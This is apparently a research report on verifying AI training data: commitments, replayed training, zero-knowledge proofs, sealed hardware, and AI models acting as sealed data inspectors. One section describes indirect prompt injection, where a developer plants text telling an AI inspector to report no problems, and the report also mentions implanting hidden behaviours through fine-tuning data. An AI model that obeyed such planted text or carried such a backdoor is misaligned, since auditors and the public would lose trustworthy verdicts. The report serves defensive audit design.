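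Suppose a supplier provided 50 million of the billion documents in a corpus. At ε = 0.1, the exponent is 5 million, which gives no protection. The published count would be 50 million, give or take about 14, so a rival would know the supplier's share to within a few millionths of a percentage point. Counting tokens instead of documents makes little difference. If the custodian counts at most 100,000 tokens from any document, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 million tokens in a corpus that may have 22 trillion.

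Tightening the budget mostly hurts the auditor. When the noise is 283 documents, the supplier's share is still accurate to about 0.00003 percentage points, but the noise would hide the 250 planted documents that Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish.

This is how differential privacy should work, since its purpose is to let people learn about large groups without learning about any one member.

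It suits users' conversations much better. A developer could protect all of one person's chats together by counting at most 500 per user and multiplying the noise by 500. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation would be about 7,100 documents, or 0.0007 percent of a billion. The auditor could still estimate how many documents cover any common topic, and the answer would reveal almost nothing about whether a particular person's chats were in the corpus.

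### What could hide the mixture

Rounding every share to the nearest 10 percentage points introduces errors of up to 5 points but doesn't hide which of its two candidate mixes the K2 Team chose. It hides even less if auditors can define their own groups of documents. The chosen mix has 36.8 percent web text, so the rounded answer is 40. The auditor then asks what share of the corpus is either web text or part of a random 12 percent of everything else. The true figure is 44.4, so the answer is still 40. With a random 13 percent, the true figure is just over 45, so the answer is 50. Together, these two answers show that the share of web text is between 36.8 and 37.5 percent. An auditor can find where the answer changes in four questions by halving the range each time. Rounding is much safer if both sides fix the list of groups in advance.

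Another way to blur the shares is to answer every question from the same random sample of 100 documents. The margin of error for web text would be about 9 percentage points, and repeating the question would not reduce it. The sample would be too small to measure anything rare.

A yes-or-no answer about a threshold reveals less than an exact figure. A regulator might need to know only whether pirated books make up more than 1 percent of the corpus. The answer doesn't distinguish 2 percent from 20, which may be acceptable if the rule only sets a 1 percent limit. The regulator should set the threshold beforehand, because an auditor who can choose a new one for each question can find a share to within one percentage point in seven questions and to within a tenth of a point in ten.

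The developer could also limit the number of answers. If a corpus has ten sources and the shares are whole percentages, there are about 4.3 trillion possible mixtures. A rival who starts with no idea would need at least 42 yes-or-no answers to be sure of finding the right one. Real rivals know more, and one who had narrowed the K2 Team's choice to the two candidates would need only one answer, to whether web text exceeds 30 percent. A limit on queries therefore works best when the developer also controls which questions auditors may ask.

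Finally, the custodian could apply differential privacy to whole sources instead of documents. This protects a supplier's share, but the noise must be large enough to hide the largest source. If one source can make up 10 percent of the corpus, even at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, too much to measure a topic with a 5 percent share. Counting no more than 1 percent of the corpus from any source would reduce the noise to 1.4 points. But the custodian would have to leave out most of the larger sources' documents, so the answer would no longer describe the corpus that trained the model.

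Source-level noise works better when the auditor counts sources. Adding or removing one supplier changes the number of suppliers that delivered test questions by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4. The auditor could clearly see that 40 suppliers had delivered such questions, but the noise would probably hide a single one.

| Protection | What the auditor loses | How a rival could still learn the mixture |
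|---|---|---|
| Shares rounded to 10 points | Up to 5 points of accuracy | By asking about overlapping groups |
| One fixed sample of 100 documents | About 9 points either way, and anything rare | By reading the rough shares of large sources |
| A fixed yes-or-no threshold | How far the share is from the threshold | By getting answers at several thresholds |
| A limit on the number of answers | Any question after the last permitted one | By combining several auditors' answers |
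| Noise that hides a whole source of up to 10 percent, at ε = 1 | About 14 points | By averaging many answers, if nobody enforces the budget |

For most audits, a short list of questions with fixed groups and thresholds would protect the mixture better than noise, and the auditor would get exact answers. Someone also has to keep a single record of every answer about the corpus. If a regulator, a court expert and a safety evaluator each have their own limit, a rival can combine their published reports. The record should also include what the developer publishes, since a rival can combine that with the auditors' answers.

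## Proving that the inspected data is the data used in training

An auditor who asks good questions and carefully records the answers can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer supplied the wrong data. Researchers studying Facebook found this out after about two years of work.

Facebook shared data with academics through Social Science One, a consortium founded in 2018. The dataset contained counts of views, clicks, shares and reactions for web addresses posted on the site. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that it had left out every US user with no detectable political leanings, about half of its US users. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, which quotes the *Washington Post*, reports that the error affected an unknown number of academic papers but did not affect the data from other countries.

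Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, found the error by comparing the dataset with Facebook's report on its most widely viewed content. The two did not match, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). Other researchers had used the dataset for two years without noticing the error.

One affected team repeated its analysis with corrected data. *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* had originally found that the dataset overstated the share of clicks going to fake news by as much as four times, because it left out rarely shared links. In the addendum (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022), which restored the missing users, the figure fell to three times, so the main conclusion still held. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests an honest mistake. But *Facebook sent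 flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reports that Facebook had promoted the dataset as a step towards openness, and quotes a researcher named Buntain saying that he and his colleagues "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data".

An AI developer could make a similar mistake, and one facing a lawsuit also has a motive to cheat. The publishers suing OpenAI allege that it misled them about what it could search. To rule out both mistakes and cheating, an auditor needs evidence that the corpus hasn't changed since training, that the developer trained the model on it, and that the developer used no other data.

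### Fingerprinting the corpus

A cryptographic commitment makes later changes to the data detectable. It relies on a hash function, *H*, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share one.

Suppose a corpus contains four documents: a novel, a recipe, a news story and a chat. The developer computes their fingerprints, *h*₁ to *h*₄, then combines them in pairs until only one is left:

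*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂) and *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)

root = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

This structure is a hash tree, or Merkle tree. The developer publishes the root before training starts. To let an auditor check later that the news story belongs to the corpus, the developer hands over the story, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The auditor computes *h*₃ from the story, then *h*₃₄, then the root, and compares it with the published one. If the developer has changed even a comma in the story, the roots won't match. For a corpus of a billion documents, the auditor needs about 30 fingerprints, roughly a kilobyte.

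The auditor never reads the other three documents, but anyone who suspects what the chat says can test their guess by computing its fingerprint and comparing it with *h*₄. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each document before fingerprinting it.

A hash tree also makes sampling more trustworthy. If the auditor chooses positions in the tree at random after the developer has published the root, the developer can't substitute more flattering documents.

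Regulators would have to require developers to publish the root before training, to prevent them from cleaning up the corpus after a lawsuit arrives. A root published the day before an inspection shows only that the data hasn't changed since then. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of the data during training, so the developer would have to add fingerprints throughout training.

A commitment does not show that the developer trained on the committed documents, or that it trained on nothing else. A developer could publish the root of a clean corpus and train on a different one. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that it could also train first on privately scraped data and then on the data it declares. All four documents in the example would pass the check even if the developer had also trained on a fifth.

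The developer can prove that a document is missing from the tree, but the proof is not very useful. If the developer sorts the fingerprints, it can reveal the two adjacent ones that the missing document's fingerprint would fall between. This rules out only an exact copy, and it doesn't work with the random numbers that protect the chats.

Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) argue in *Holding Secrets Accountable* that even a trustworthy auditor is not enough, because the parties may alter their data between training and the audit. Their system issues a cryptographic receipt that links the model to its training data. But the receipt can be trusted only if someone has established that training used that data.

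### Looking for traces of training

An auditor could train the model again on the inspected data and compare the results, but this would take as much computation as the original training. The results would also differ slightly even if the data were the same, because computers round numbers as they add them, and chips that add in a different order can get different final digits.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a test that requires less computation. The developer gives the auditor the training data in the order it was used, the training code, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The auditor sees all of this, so the method protects secrets only if the test runs in a secure room.

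The test relies on a model's tendency to predict a document unusually well just after training on it. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues measure

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on documents held out of training − loss on *d*

where loss is the model's prediction error. If the developer says that the model read a batch of documents just before the seventh checkpoint, *M* should jump at that checkpoint. If it doesn't, the developer probably skipped the documents or invented the checkpoint.

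A dishonest developer might instead try to construct a false dataset that would produce the real model. To prevent this, the developer has to compute a random seed from the fingerprints of all the documents. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the documents, so changing one letter in one document reshuffles the whole corpus, and the new order won't match the checkpoints.

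The method is much better at finding documents that the developer falsely claims to have used than documents it hid, because an auditor can't measure *M* for a document they have never seen. When Choi and colleagues added 5 percent undeclared computer code to one stretch of training, the memorisation test didn't detect it. The weights did change by a suspicious amount, and retraining that stretch exposed the difference. But they acknowledge that a modest amount of data added to a few stretches would go undetected, and that the method can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden triggers. Both are among the main things an auditor would look for. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the developer can't compute the seed from data that doesn't exist yet.

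### Replaying parts of the run

The auditor can exactly repeat randomly chosen stretches of training instead of relying on traces. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) designed such a system for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model and want to check the work.

The company records a fingerprint of the data and the model's state at every update, along with the loss and the size of the change to the weights. It also saves regular checkpoints. After training, it seals the records with a final fingerprint. The auditor chooses which updates to check only after the records are sealed. For each one, the auditor loads the checkpoint before it, repeats the training from there and checks whether the results match the records bit for bit. The auditor sees the model and the documents used in the repeated training, but not the rest of the data.

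In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 updates and planted three violations: a false loss, a false report of how much the weights had changed, and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten updates at random. The first seven passed, but the eighth contained the false weight report, which gave the change as zero when it was about 0.085, and the auditor stopped there. Separate checks aimed at the other two violations caught both. Training took about six minutes and the audit about two and a half.

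Random checks are weak against a developer that cheats only once. If *k* of *N* updates are false and the auditor draws *s* of them, the chance of drawing at least one false update is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 10 draws from 200 updates, the chance is 41 percent if ten updates are false but only 5 percent if one is. To have a 90 percent chance of drawing a single false update, the auditor would have to draw 180.

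The researchers tried to improve these odds by concentrating on updates with unusual records. This worked when the developer had secretly changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, but not when it had skipped updates. The 15 percent of updates with the most unusual records included 9 of 15 learning-rate changes but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. In a test on a smaller model, for the same target chance of finding the tampering, the method cut the median audit time by 49 or 67 percent for changed learning rates but raised it by 38 percent for skipped updates. A developer that knows the method could also make its records look ordinary.

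A more basic gap for a data audit is that *ReplayAudit*'s prototype doesn't confirm that the replayed documents belong to a corpus the developer committed to beforehand, although it does confirm that they match their recorded fingerprints. The design includes a hash tree to check membership in the corpus, but the prototype doesn't implement it. The auditor also needs the same type of chip and the same software as the developer.

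In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) check updates while training is running. Their software signs a record of every update and replays 1 percent of the updates. An auditor who has the model and the data can then reliably check whether a particular document was used. In tests, their method caught nearly all additions, removals and substitutions large enough to matter, including additions that Choi's method missed.

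Those tests spread the changes evenly over training. A check that replays 1 percent of updates would have about a 92 percent chance of catching at least one undeclared document if the developer spread 250 of them over 250 updates, but only a 1 percent chance if all 250 fitted into one update. The practical version of the software also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on its own computers, which is a strong assumption to make about a company under investigation.

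If auditors replayed every update, the result would not depend on luck. In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 400 billion tokens in a way that lets anyone repeat any of its roughly 81,000 updates, bit for bit, on ordinary processors and graphics cards. Volunteers can divide the updates among themselves. The corpus is public, but auditors could replay training on a secret corpus the same way inside a secure room.

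### Proofs that hide the data

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets the auditor check every update without seeing the data or the weights. The developer writes the training computation as a huge set of equations and proves it knows hidden numbers that satisfy all of them.

The proof encodes the equations as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so a false calculation can look right at no more than *d* points. If the degree is a billion and the auditor picks one of about 2²⁵⁶ points at random, a false calculation has practically no chance of passing. The developer has to commit to its polynomials before the auditor picks the point, so that it can't adjust them to fit.

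*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ZkAudit. The developer publishes commitments to its data and final weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. The auditor then sends a question written as a program. The developer runs it on the hidden data and returns the answer with a second proof. The auditor learns the answer and the model's architecture (the layout of its network), and can check each proof in about 10 milliseconds.

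Unlike a random replay, the proof covers every step from the starting weights to the finished model, so it rules out undeclared data even in a single update. It doesn't detect harmful documents in the declared data unless the auditor asks the right question. The developer could also release a different model, so the auditor has to compare the fingerprint of the proven weights with that of the model the public uses.

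The tests used small image classifiers and a simple film recommender. One copyright check compared 1,020 flower photographs with a rights holder's image and cost $108, or about 10 cents per photograph. At that price, checking a billion documents would cost $100 million. Proving a single training update on one image took between 47 seconds and more than five minutes on the full-sized classifier, depending on numerical precision.

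Later systems can handle language models, but only for fine-tuning. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey of proof costs, reports that the VeriLoRA system takes two to four minutes to prove one update for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the update itself.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof of fine-tuning that also covers a data policy, including quotas. The proof fails if the developer uses a document outside the committed set or exceeds a quota. An auditor could therefore confirm that the developer had respected a limit on one kind of data without learning the actual share, which would help developers protect their data mixtures.

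*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that a proof of training normally reveals the training procedure, which, like the data, is often a trade secret.

### The distance to frontier models

| Method | Largest model tested | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choi's memorisation tests | 1 billion parameters | 1.3 percent of the training computation, plus any retraining |
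| ReplayAudit | 7 billion for a full audit, 14 billion for exact replay; fine-tuning only | Training 13 to 50 percent slower at 7 billion, plus the audit |
| Training Witnesses | 2 billion | Training up to 19 percent slower |
| Open-1B | 1.6 billion | Training about five times slower, plus the replays |
| ZkAudit | Small image classifiers | About 10 cents per image for a copyright check, plus the proof of training |
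| VeriLoRA | 13 billion; fine-tuning only | About 1,000 times the computation time |

None of these methods has been used at close to the scale of a frontier pretraining run. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so Open-1B needed about 4 × 10²¹ operations. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, needed about 10,000 times as many. Proofs like VeriLoRA's are even further from that scale, since at a thousand times the cost of training, proving a $100 million run would cost $100 billion.

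In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) suggest that a different design could reduce the training overhead to between 2 and 10 percent. The developer would commit to its data, procedure and starting weights, and its computers would publish fingerprints of intermediate results during training. The auditor would install a device to fingerprint the traffic between the computers, so that the developer couldn't invent records of a run that never happened. The developer would then have to produce proofs only for randomly chosen steps.

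They estimate that a working prototype would take about three years. The percentages are also estimates, and the design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. These omissions are serious because many leading models rely on at least one of these techniques. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also combines network devices with random checks, but its main method is to replay the chosen steps on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they improve. Replaying seems the better choice for the next few years because it doesn't require a thousandfold improvement in the proofs.

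Fine-tuning is a more realistic place to start. Sheshadri and colleagues were able to implant a hidden behaviour with 6,000 conversations. At 32 conversations per update, that is about 190 updates, few enough for an auditor to replay all of them on the developer's machines. The auditor would also need fingerprints of the model before and after fine-tuning, to make sure the developer hadn't added another round of training before or after the one replayed.

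### Records, people and the model itself

For pretraining, an auditor today has to rely mostly on ordinary evidence, such as computing records, which can reveal large omissions. If a developer declares 15 trillion tokens but its machines did enough computation to train on 20 trillion, the developer needs to explain the difference. But computing records can't reveal the omission of 200,000 pirated books. At 100,000 tokens each, the books come to 20 billion tokens, which is 0.1 percent of 20 trillion, and no estimate based on these records is that precise.

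Storage logs are better for finding particular datasets. They can show when someone downloaded a folder, which training job read it and when someone deleted it. The developer could edit the logs, so it should send a fingerprint of each day's entries to an outside body. The auditor can then compare the logs with purchase records. If an invoice lists a dataset that is missing from the inspected corpus, the auditor has good reason to ask about it, and the supplier has its own copy of the invoice.

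Staff can explain what the records leave out. An auditor could interview engineers separately about which datasets they removed and why, then look for the corresponding log entries. Engineers can forget, and a company can coach them, so their answers are most useful when other evidence confirms them. A whistleblower can reveal a dataset that no auditor knew to ask about, much as an anonymous email alerted UK Biobank to the sale of its data. But a regulator can't count on someone coming forward, and the lack of a whistleblower is poor evidence that a corpus is complete.

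The model's output can also be evidence against the developer's account of the training data. If the model reproduces several pages of a novel that a search cannot find in the inspected corpus, the corpus is probably incomplete or the search is faulty. A mismatch of this kind exposed Facebook's error, and checking for it requires only access to the model and a copy of the novel. If the model can't reproduce the novel, the auditor learns little, because models memorise only a small part of their training data.

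## Sealed hardware and AI models as inspectors

An auditor who replays part of a training run needs a copy of both the model and the documents. Zero-knowledge proofs would keep both hidden, but the proofs are still too slow for large models. A trusted execution environment is a much faster way to run an agreed program on secret data. It is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Intel and AMD sell processors with this feature, Nvidia sells AI chips with it, and the large cloud companies rent them out.

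The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that secure enclaves let different parties run the chip, secure it and control the data. A cloud company can run the computer without seeing what its customer computes, as long as the customer trusts the chip's manufacturer.

### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a developer's fine-tuning data contains questions from a secret safety test. The developer won't show the data, and the auditor won't show the questions. With a sealed machine, they could proceed like this:

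1. Both sides read the program that will compare the two sets of text, and compute its fingerprint.
2. The sealed machine starts the program and creates two matching keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a file, but only the secret key, which never leaves the machine, can decrypt it.
3. The auditor sends the machine a new random number. The hardware signs a statement containing the program's fingerprint, the public key and the random number. This statement is the attestation.
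4. Both sides check the signature against the manufacturer's records and compare the fingerprint with their own. The random number proves that the statement is not a copy of an old one.
5. The developer encrypts the data and the auditor encrypts the questions, and both send them in.
6. The program releases the agreed result, such as "12 questions found". The machine signs a second statement with the fingerprints of the program, the data, the questions and the result.
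7. The machine shuts down and erases its memory.

In symbols, the attestation in step 3 is

Sign_*K*(*H*(program), public key, random number)

where *H* is the hash function that makes fingerprints and *K* is a secret signing key that the hardware protects. If the developer added a line to copy out the test questions, *H*(program) would change and the auditor would refuse to send them.

Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether it was well designed. For example, if the agreed program prints the confidential data, the hardware will still sign the output. Attestation also doesn't show whether the developer loaded the real training corpus, so the auditor has to compare the data's fingerprint with one the developer published before training.

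Clearing the hardware after a job can be awkward. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) warned in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no mechanism to guarantee that nothing remained from the previous job, so operators had to take precautions such as cutting the power.

### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used this procedure to test a secret model with secret questions. The developer loads the encrypted model, and the auditor loads the encrypted questions and scoring code. The only output is an overall score, which goes into a public log with the fingerprints of the model and the test. People who later use the model on sealed hardware can check that it is the one that was tested.

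Their prototype ran on Amazon's sealed machines, which had no graphics chips. They used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit the available memory, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The compressed model answered 51.4 percent of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for an uncompressed copy on an ordinary graphics chip.

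The sealed model produced 1.84 tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An uncompressed copy on a graphics chip produced 202 tokens a second and cost 12 cents per 100,000. The sealed model was compressed, and the same compressed model cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens on an unsealed processor of the same kind. Sealing therefore roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a graphics chip accounted for most of the 48-fold difference between the sealed model and the uncompressed copy.

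Sealed graphics chips have removed most of that overhead. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites benchmarks in which sealed hardware adds less than 7 percent overhead.

Getting people to agree on a test may take longer than running it. OpenMined ran the biology-question trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute on a sealed H100, using a small public model and five rows of data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports that the participants took 28 minutes to write, approve and run one test, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds of that time. Two organisations in a dispute would presumably need much longer.

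### A model that reads the data and gives a verdict

An ordinary program can find leaked test questions, but it can't determine whether a conversation teaches a model to deceive people. Cryptography has the same limitation, because someone has to express the question as an exact calculation. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a capable AI model could answer such questions as a trusted third party. Both sides would agree on the model, its instructions and the answers it may give. The system around the model would block any other output, and the model would keep nothing afterwards.

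In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data insecurely. The model reads the company's code and database and may output only "YES" or "NO". A query about training data could work the same way:

| Part of the query | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | 6,000 fine-tuning conversations |
| Question | Does any conversation show the model hiding a mistake from the user? |
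| Permitted answers | Yes or no |
| Verdict | Yes |
| Information released | At most 1 bit |

The auditor doesn't learn which conversation it was or what the mistake was. A verdict chosen from *m* permitted answers releases at most log₂ *m* bits, so one chosen from four would release at most 2 bits.

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is weaker than cryptography because it depends on how a model behaves, not on a mathematical proof. When they tried an early model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on a puzzle with an exact answer, it was right only 35 percent of the time. They also noticed that the model was better at writing code to check the answer than at checking it directly. Models have improved a great deal since then, but it still makes sense for an inspector to use ordinary code to count things and its own judgement for questions of meaning.

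Cost is another reason to limit what the model reads. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations per token, so reading the K2 Team's 22 trillion tokens would take about 3.5 × 10²³ operations. On chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second and cost $3 an hour, this would cost about $730,000. A model 100 times larger would cost about $73 million. Reading the 6,000 conversations, at 1,000 tokens each, would cost about 20 cents with the small model and about $20 with the large one. A large model could therefore read all of that fine-tuning data, but a cheaper search would first have to select which web documents it reads.

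### Agentic Witnessing

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes the most detailed test of a sealed inspector so far. Before the audit, the data's owner computes a fingerprint of every file and signs the list of fingerprints. The inspector can then list the files, search them or open one, and the audit stops if a file no longer matches its fingerprint. A second AI model, outside the sealed machine, works for the auditor and breaks a broad question into narrow ones. The inspector can answer each only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a simple filter blocks anything else.

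Both sides sign a running record of every file request and answer. The auditor gets a signed certificate for each verdict. The inspector's reasoning goes into a separate encrypted report that only the data owner can open.

Rowstron tried this on the public code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. The system assessed whether the code implemented the paper and had produced its results, whether the code was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes.

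The system did well on the first two questions. When Rowstron gave it the wrong paper for each codebase, all 42 answers were "no". With the right papers, 37 of the 42 were "yes", and the other five answers also seemed correct when he checked them. In an audit of Rowstron's own project, the system flagged that the draft paper described a limit on questions, which the code did not yet include.

The other three questions concerned only the code, so switching papers should not have affected the answers. But 18 of the 63 answers (29 percent) changed between the two runs. (Rowstron's figure of less than 20 percent also counts the first two questions.) On whether the cryptography was correct, the answer changed from "no" to "yes" for four codebases and from "yes" to "no" for one.

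Rowstron also gave a coding tool full access to the code and asked it to check the 105 verdicts from the run with the right papers. It disagreed with 11, all on the last three questions. In one case the sealed system had called a codebase complete, but the tool found that the source files were empty. The tool used a Gemini model, as the inspector did, and saw the inspector's verdicts, so it may have repeated some of the inspector's mistakes.

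The experiment tested the inspector's judgement but not the sealed hardware, which Rowstron only simulated. The inspector sent what it read to Gemini on Google's servers, because small models that fit inside the sealed machine were less capable. An AI developer would be unlikely to send its training data to a competitor. The largest codebase was only 25.5 megabytes, and the K2 Team's corpus is about 3.5 million times larger.

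### When the verdict is wrong

Before relying on an inspector, auditors can measure its error rate by giving it datasets with known answers, as Rowstron did with the wrong papers, and asking each question several times. If the answer changes from run to run, they should treat it as "unsure" and make the question more precise. "Does any file contain a password?" is likely to get a more consistent answer than "Is this good code?"

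A developer also needs a way to challenge a false accusation. The proposed "auditor in a box" runs an openly available model on sealed hardware, following a plan that both sides have signed. If the model reports a violation, the developer can submit more context or suggest a follow-up question, which the model processes inside the same machine. A public log records every appeal, so anyone can see if a developer kept rewording its explanation until one worked.

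An appeal process helps only with false alarms, since a developer won't appeal a verdict that wrongly clears it. To find wrongly cleared data, a person could read a random sample of the cleared data in a secure room.

### Text that misleads the inspector

A developer could hide a sentence in its data that tells any AI model reading it to report no problems. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Rowstron acknowledges that his design can't prevent it, because the inspector has to read the files. He relies on deterrence instead. The developer has to plant the text before seeing any questions, and the signed record shows which version of a file the inspector opened. The auditor can also ask whether the data contains any such instructions.

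This deterrent is weaker than it sounds. The auditor can't open the detailed report without the developer's key, so may need a court order to get the evidence. If the trick works, the verdict is clean and nobody has a reason to seek that order. Web text also already contains such instructions, some written by strangers and some quoted in articles about the problem, so finding one in the training data is weak evidence that the developer planted it.

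A safer design would start a fresh copy of the model for each document and have an ordinary program count the verdicts. A misleading sentence could then affect only the verdict on the document that contains it. To hide 1,000 bad documents, the developer would have to plant such a sentence in each, and a search might find the repetition. This design doesn't work for problems that appear only when documents are read together.

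### Verdicts that add up

Rowstron proposes a limit of about 40 questions per session, which works like a privacy budget. At 2 bits per answer, a session can release at most 80 bits, enough for about ten characters of text. That is too little to copy a document or even a 256-bit password, but four sessions would be enough for the password.

It would not protect a data mixture, because an auditor who used all four answers efficiently could extract the 42 bits of a ten-source mixture in 21 questions. As with other limits on answers, both sides also need a fixed list of questions and a single count for all auditors. The auditor-in-a-box proposal suggests automating a check that releases one bit each week. A human auditor would first work inside the company to find out what to ask, then return periodically to make sure the check still covers the real data.

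The time an answer takes can also reveal information about the data. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but 40 questions would then take more than 13 hours. Duddu and He hide the length of the real answer by padding every answer to the same length, then removing the padding.

Duddu and He also allow their model to answer in sentences, which is more useful than a one-word verdict but harder to control. Their system ran on real sealed hardware with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained each model to withhold sensitive details, and had a second model check its answers and rewrite any that revealed them. They report negligible leakage, but they used the same type of model, Qwen3-8B, to check the answers and to score the leakage, so the scorer may have missed the same leaks as the checker. For most audits, a short list of permitted answers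 is safer because a simple program can enforce it.

Information can also leak to the developer. In Rowstron's design, the developer's computer supplies each file the inspector opens, so the developer can see which files were opened. The developer also receives all the auditor's questions in the final report. Duddu and He prevent the first leak by having the model read every record in the same order for every question, which is practical for 6,000 conversations but not for a whole corpus.

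### Choosing a model both sides accept

Neither side should have to rely on a model that the other could have rigged. Shumailov and colleagues say that, in practice, full attestation requires a model whose weights are public. Both sides can then test the model beforehand and use its fingerprint to confirm that the same model ran in the audit. But the developer can also try text on its own copy until it finds some that reliably fools the model.

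Keeping the model secret would make it harder to practise fooling it, but one side would have to trust a model it can't examine. A rival that built the model could also use its verdicts as a code, for example by making it raise a false alarm whenever it detected a certain training technique. One suggestion is to use five models from companies in different countries and release only the majority verdict, so that a cheat would have to control or fool three of them. The same trick might still fool models trained on similar data.

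### When the developer owns the machine

In September and October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the sealed hardware in widely used Intel and AMD processors. The news site SecurityWeek reports that the October attack worked against both companies' latest protections and also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips, which relies on those processors. It also reports that the researchers behind one of the earlier attacks confirmed that software updates could not fix the weakness.

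Both manufacturers replied that their products were not designed to resist this kind of physical attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the October findings did not change Intel's position, and AMD's security notice of October 2025 says AMD planned no fix. Intel had also urged customers to guard their machines. AMD has sometimes done more than its policy requires. In December 2025 it released extra protection against a different physical attack, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as also outside the product's intended scope.

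Schneier objects that sealed hardware is supposed to protect against physical access. The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a bank that mainly fears hackers and rents a computer in a guarded building. It is much less reassuring for an audit on the developer's own machine, because the developer is under investigation and has physical access. The 2025 research undermines Trask and colleagues' claim that nobody needed to trust the company hosting the sealed machine.

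A developer already has its own corpus, so it would not break the seal to read the data. It might do so to read the auditor's secret test questions, or to forge an attestation for a verdict that the agreed program never produced. Putting the machine in the auditor's office would only reverse the problem:

| Who holds the machine | What they could do by defeating the hardware |
|---|---|
| Developer | Read the auditor's questions or forge a favourable verdict |
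| Auditor | Read the corpus |
| Neutral host | Any of these, but with less reason to |

A neutral host would have to prove that the machine is in its building. Ordinary attestation identifies the program and the type of chip, but not who has the machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Flashbots, a group that develops blockchain software, has added a check that a sealed machine is running in Google's cloud.

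Large cloud companies have strong physical security, including armed guards and biometric locks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that this doesn't rule out a dishonest employee or a secret legal demand from a government. Google and Amazon also train AI models, so they are not neutral hosts for a competitor's training data.

Running the same audit at two hosts would make a false verdict easier to catch, because a host that cheated would give a different answer from the other. But both hosts would hold the corpus, and either could leak it. Schnabl and colleagues describe the same trade-off for an audit that uses several manufacturers' chips.

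An independent operator could instead bring its own sealed machine to the developer's site, lock it in a cage and guard it during the audit, so that no complete copy of the corpus has to leave the site. The operator would have to keep the developer's staff away from the machine until the auditor's questions and the signing keys had been erased.

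## Datasets that are illegal or dangerous to read

An auditor who reads a web page or a chat in a training corpus usually does no harm unless they pass it on. But in many countries it is a crime just to possess images of child sexual abuse. An auditor who reads a document about biological weapons will remember what it says, and one who reads a working password can use it to log in to someone's account. The auditor needs to find out how much of this data the corpus contains and whether the developer removed it, preferably without seeing any of it.

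### Hash matching

Hash matching finds copies of known abuse images without anyone looking at them. Child-protection organisations such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) keep lists of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of images that reviewers have confirmed as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Software computes a hash for each image in a dataset and checks it against the list.

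The kind of fingerprint that goes into a hash tree matches only exact copies, so resizing a photograph is enough to defeat it. Perceptual fingerprints, such as those from Microsoft's PhotoDNA, change little when someone resizes or compresses an image. Let *f*(*x*) be the perceptual fingerprint of image *x*, and let *d* measure how much two fingerprints differ. The software flags *x* if, for some image *y* on the list,

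*d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) ≤ *t*

A higher threshold *t* catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

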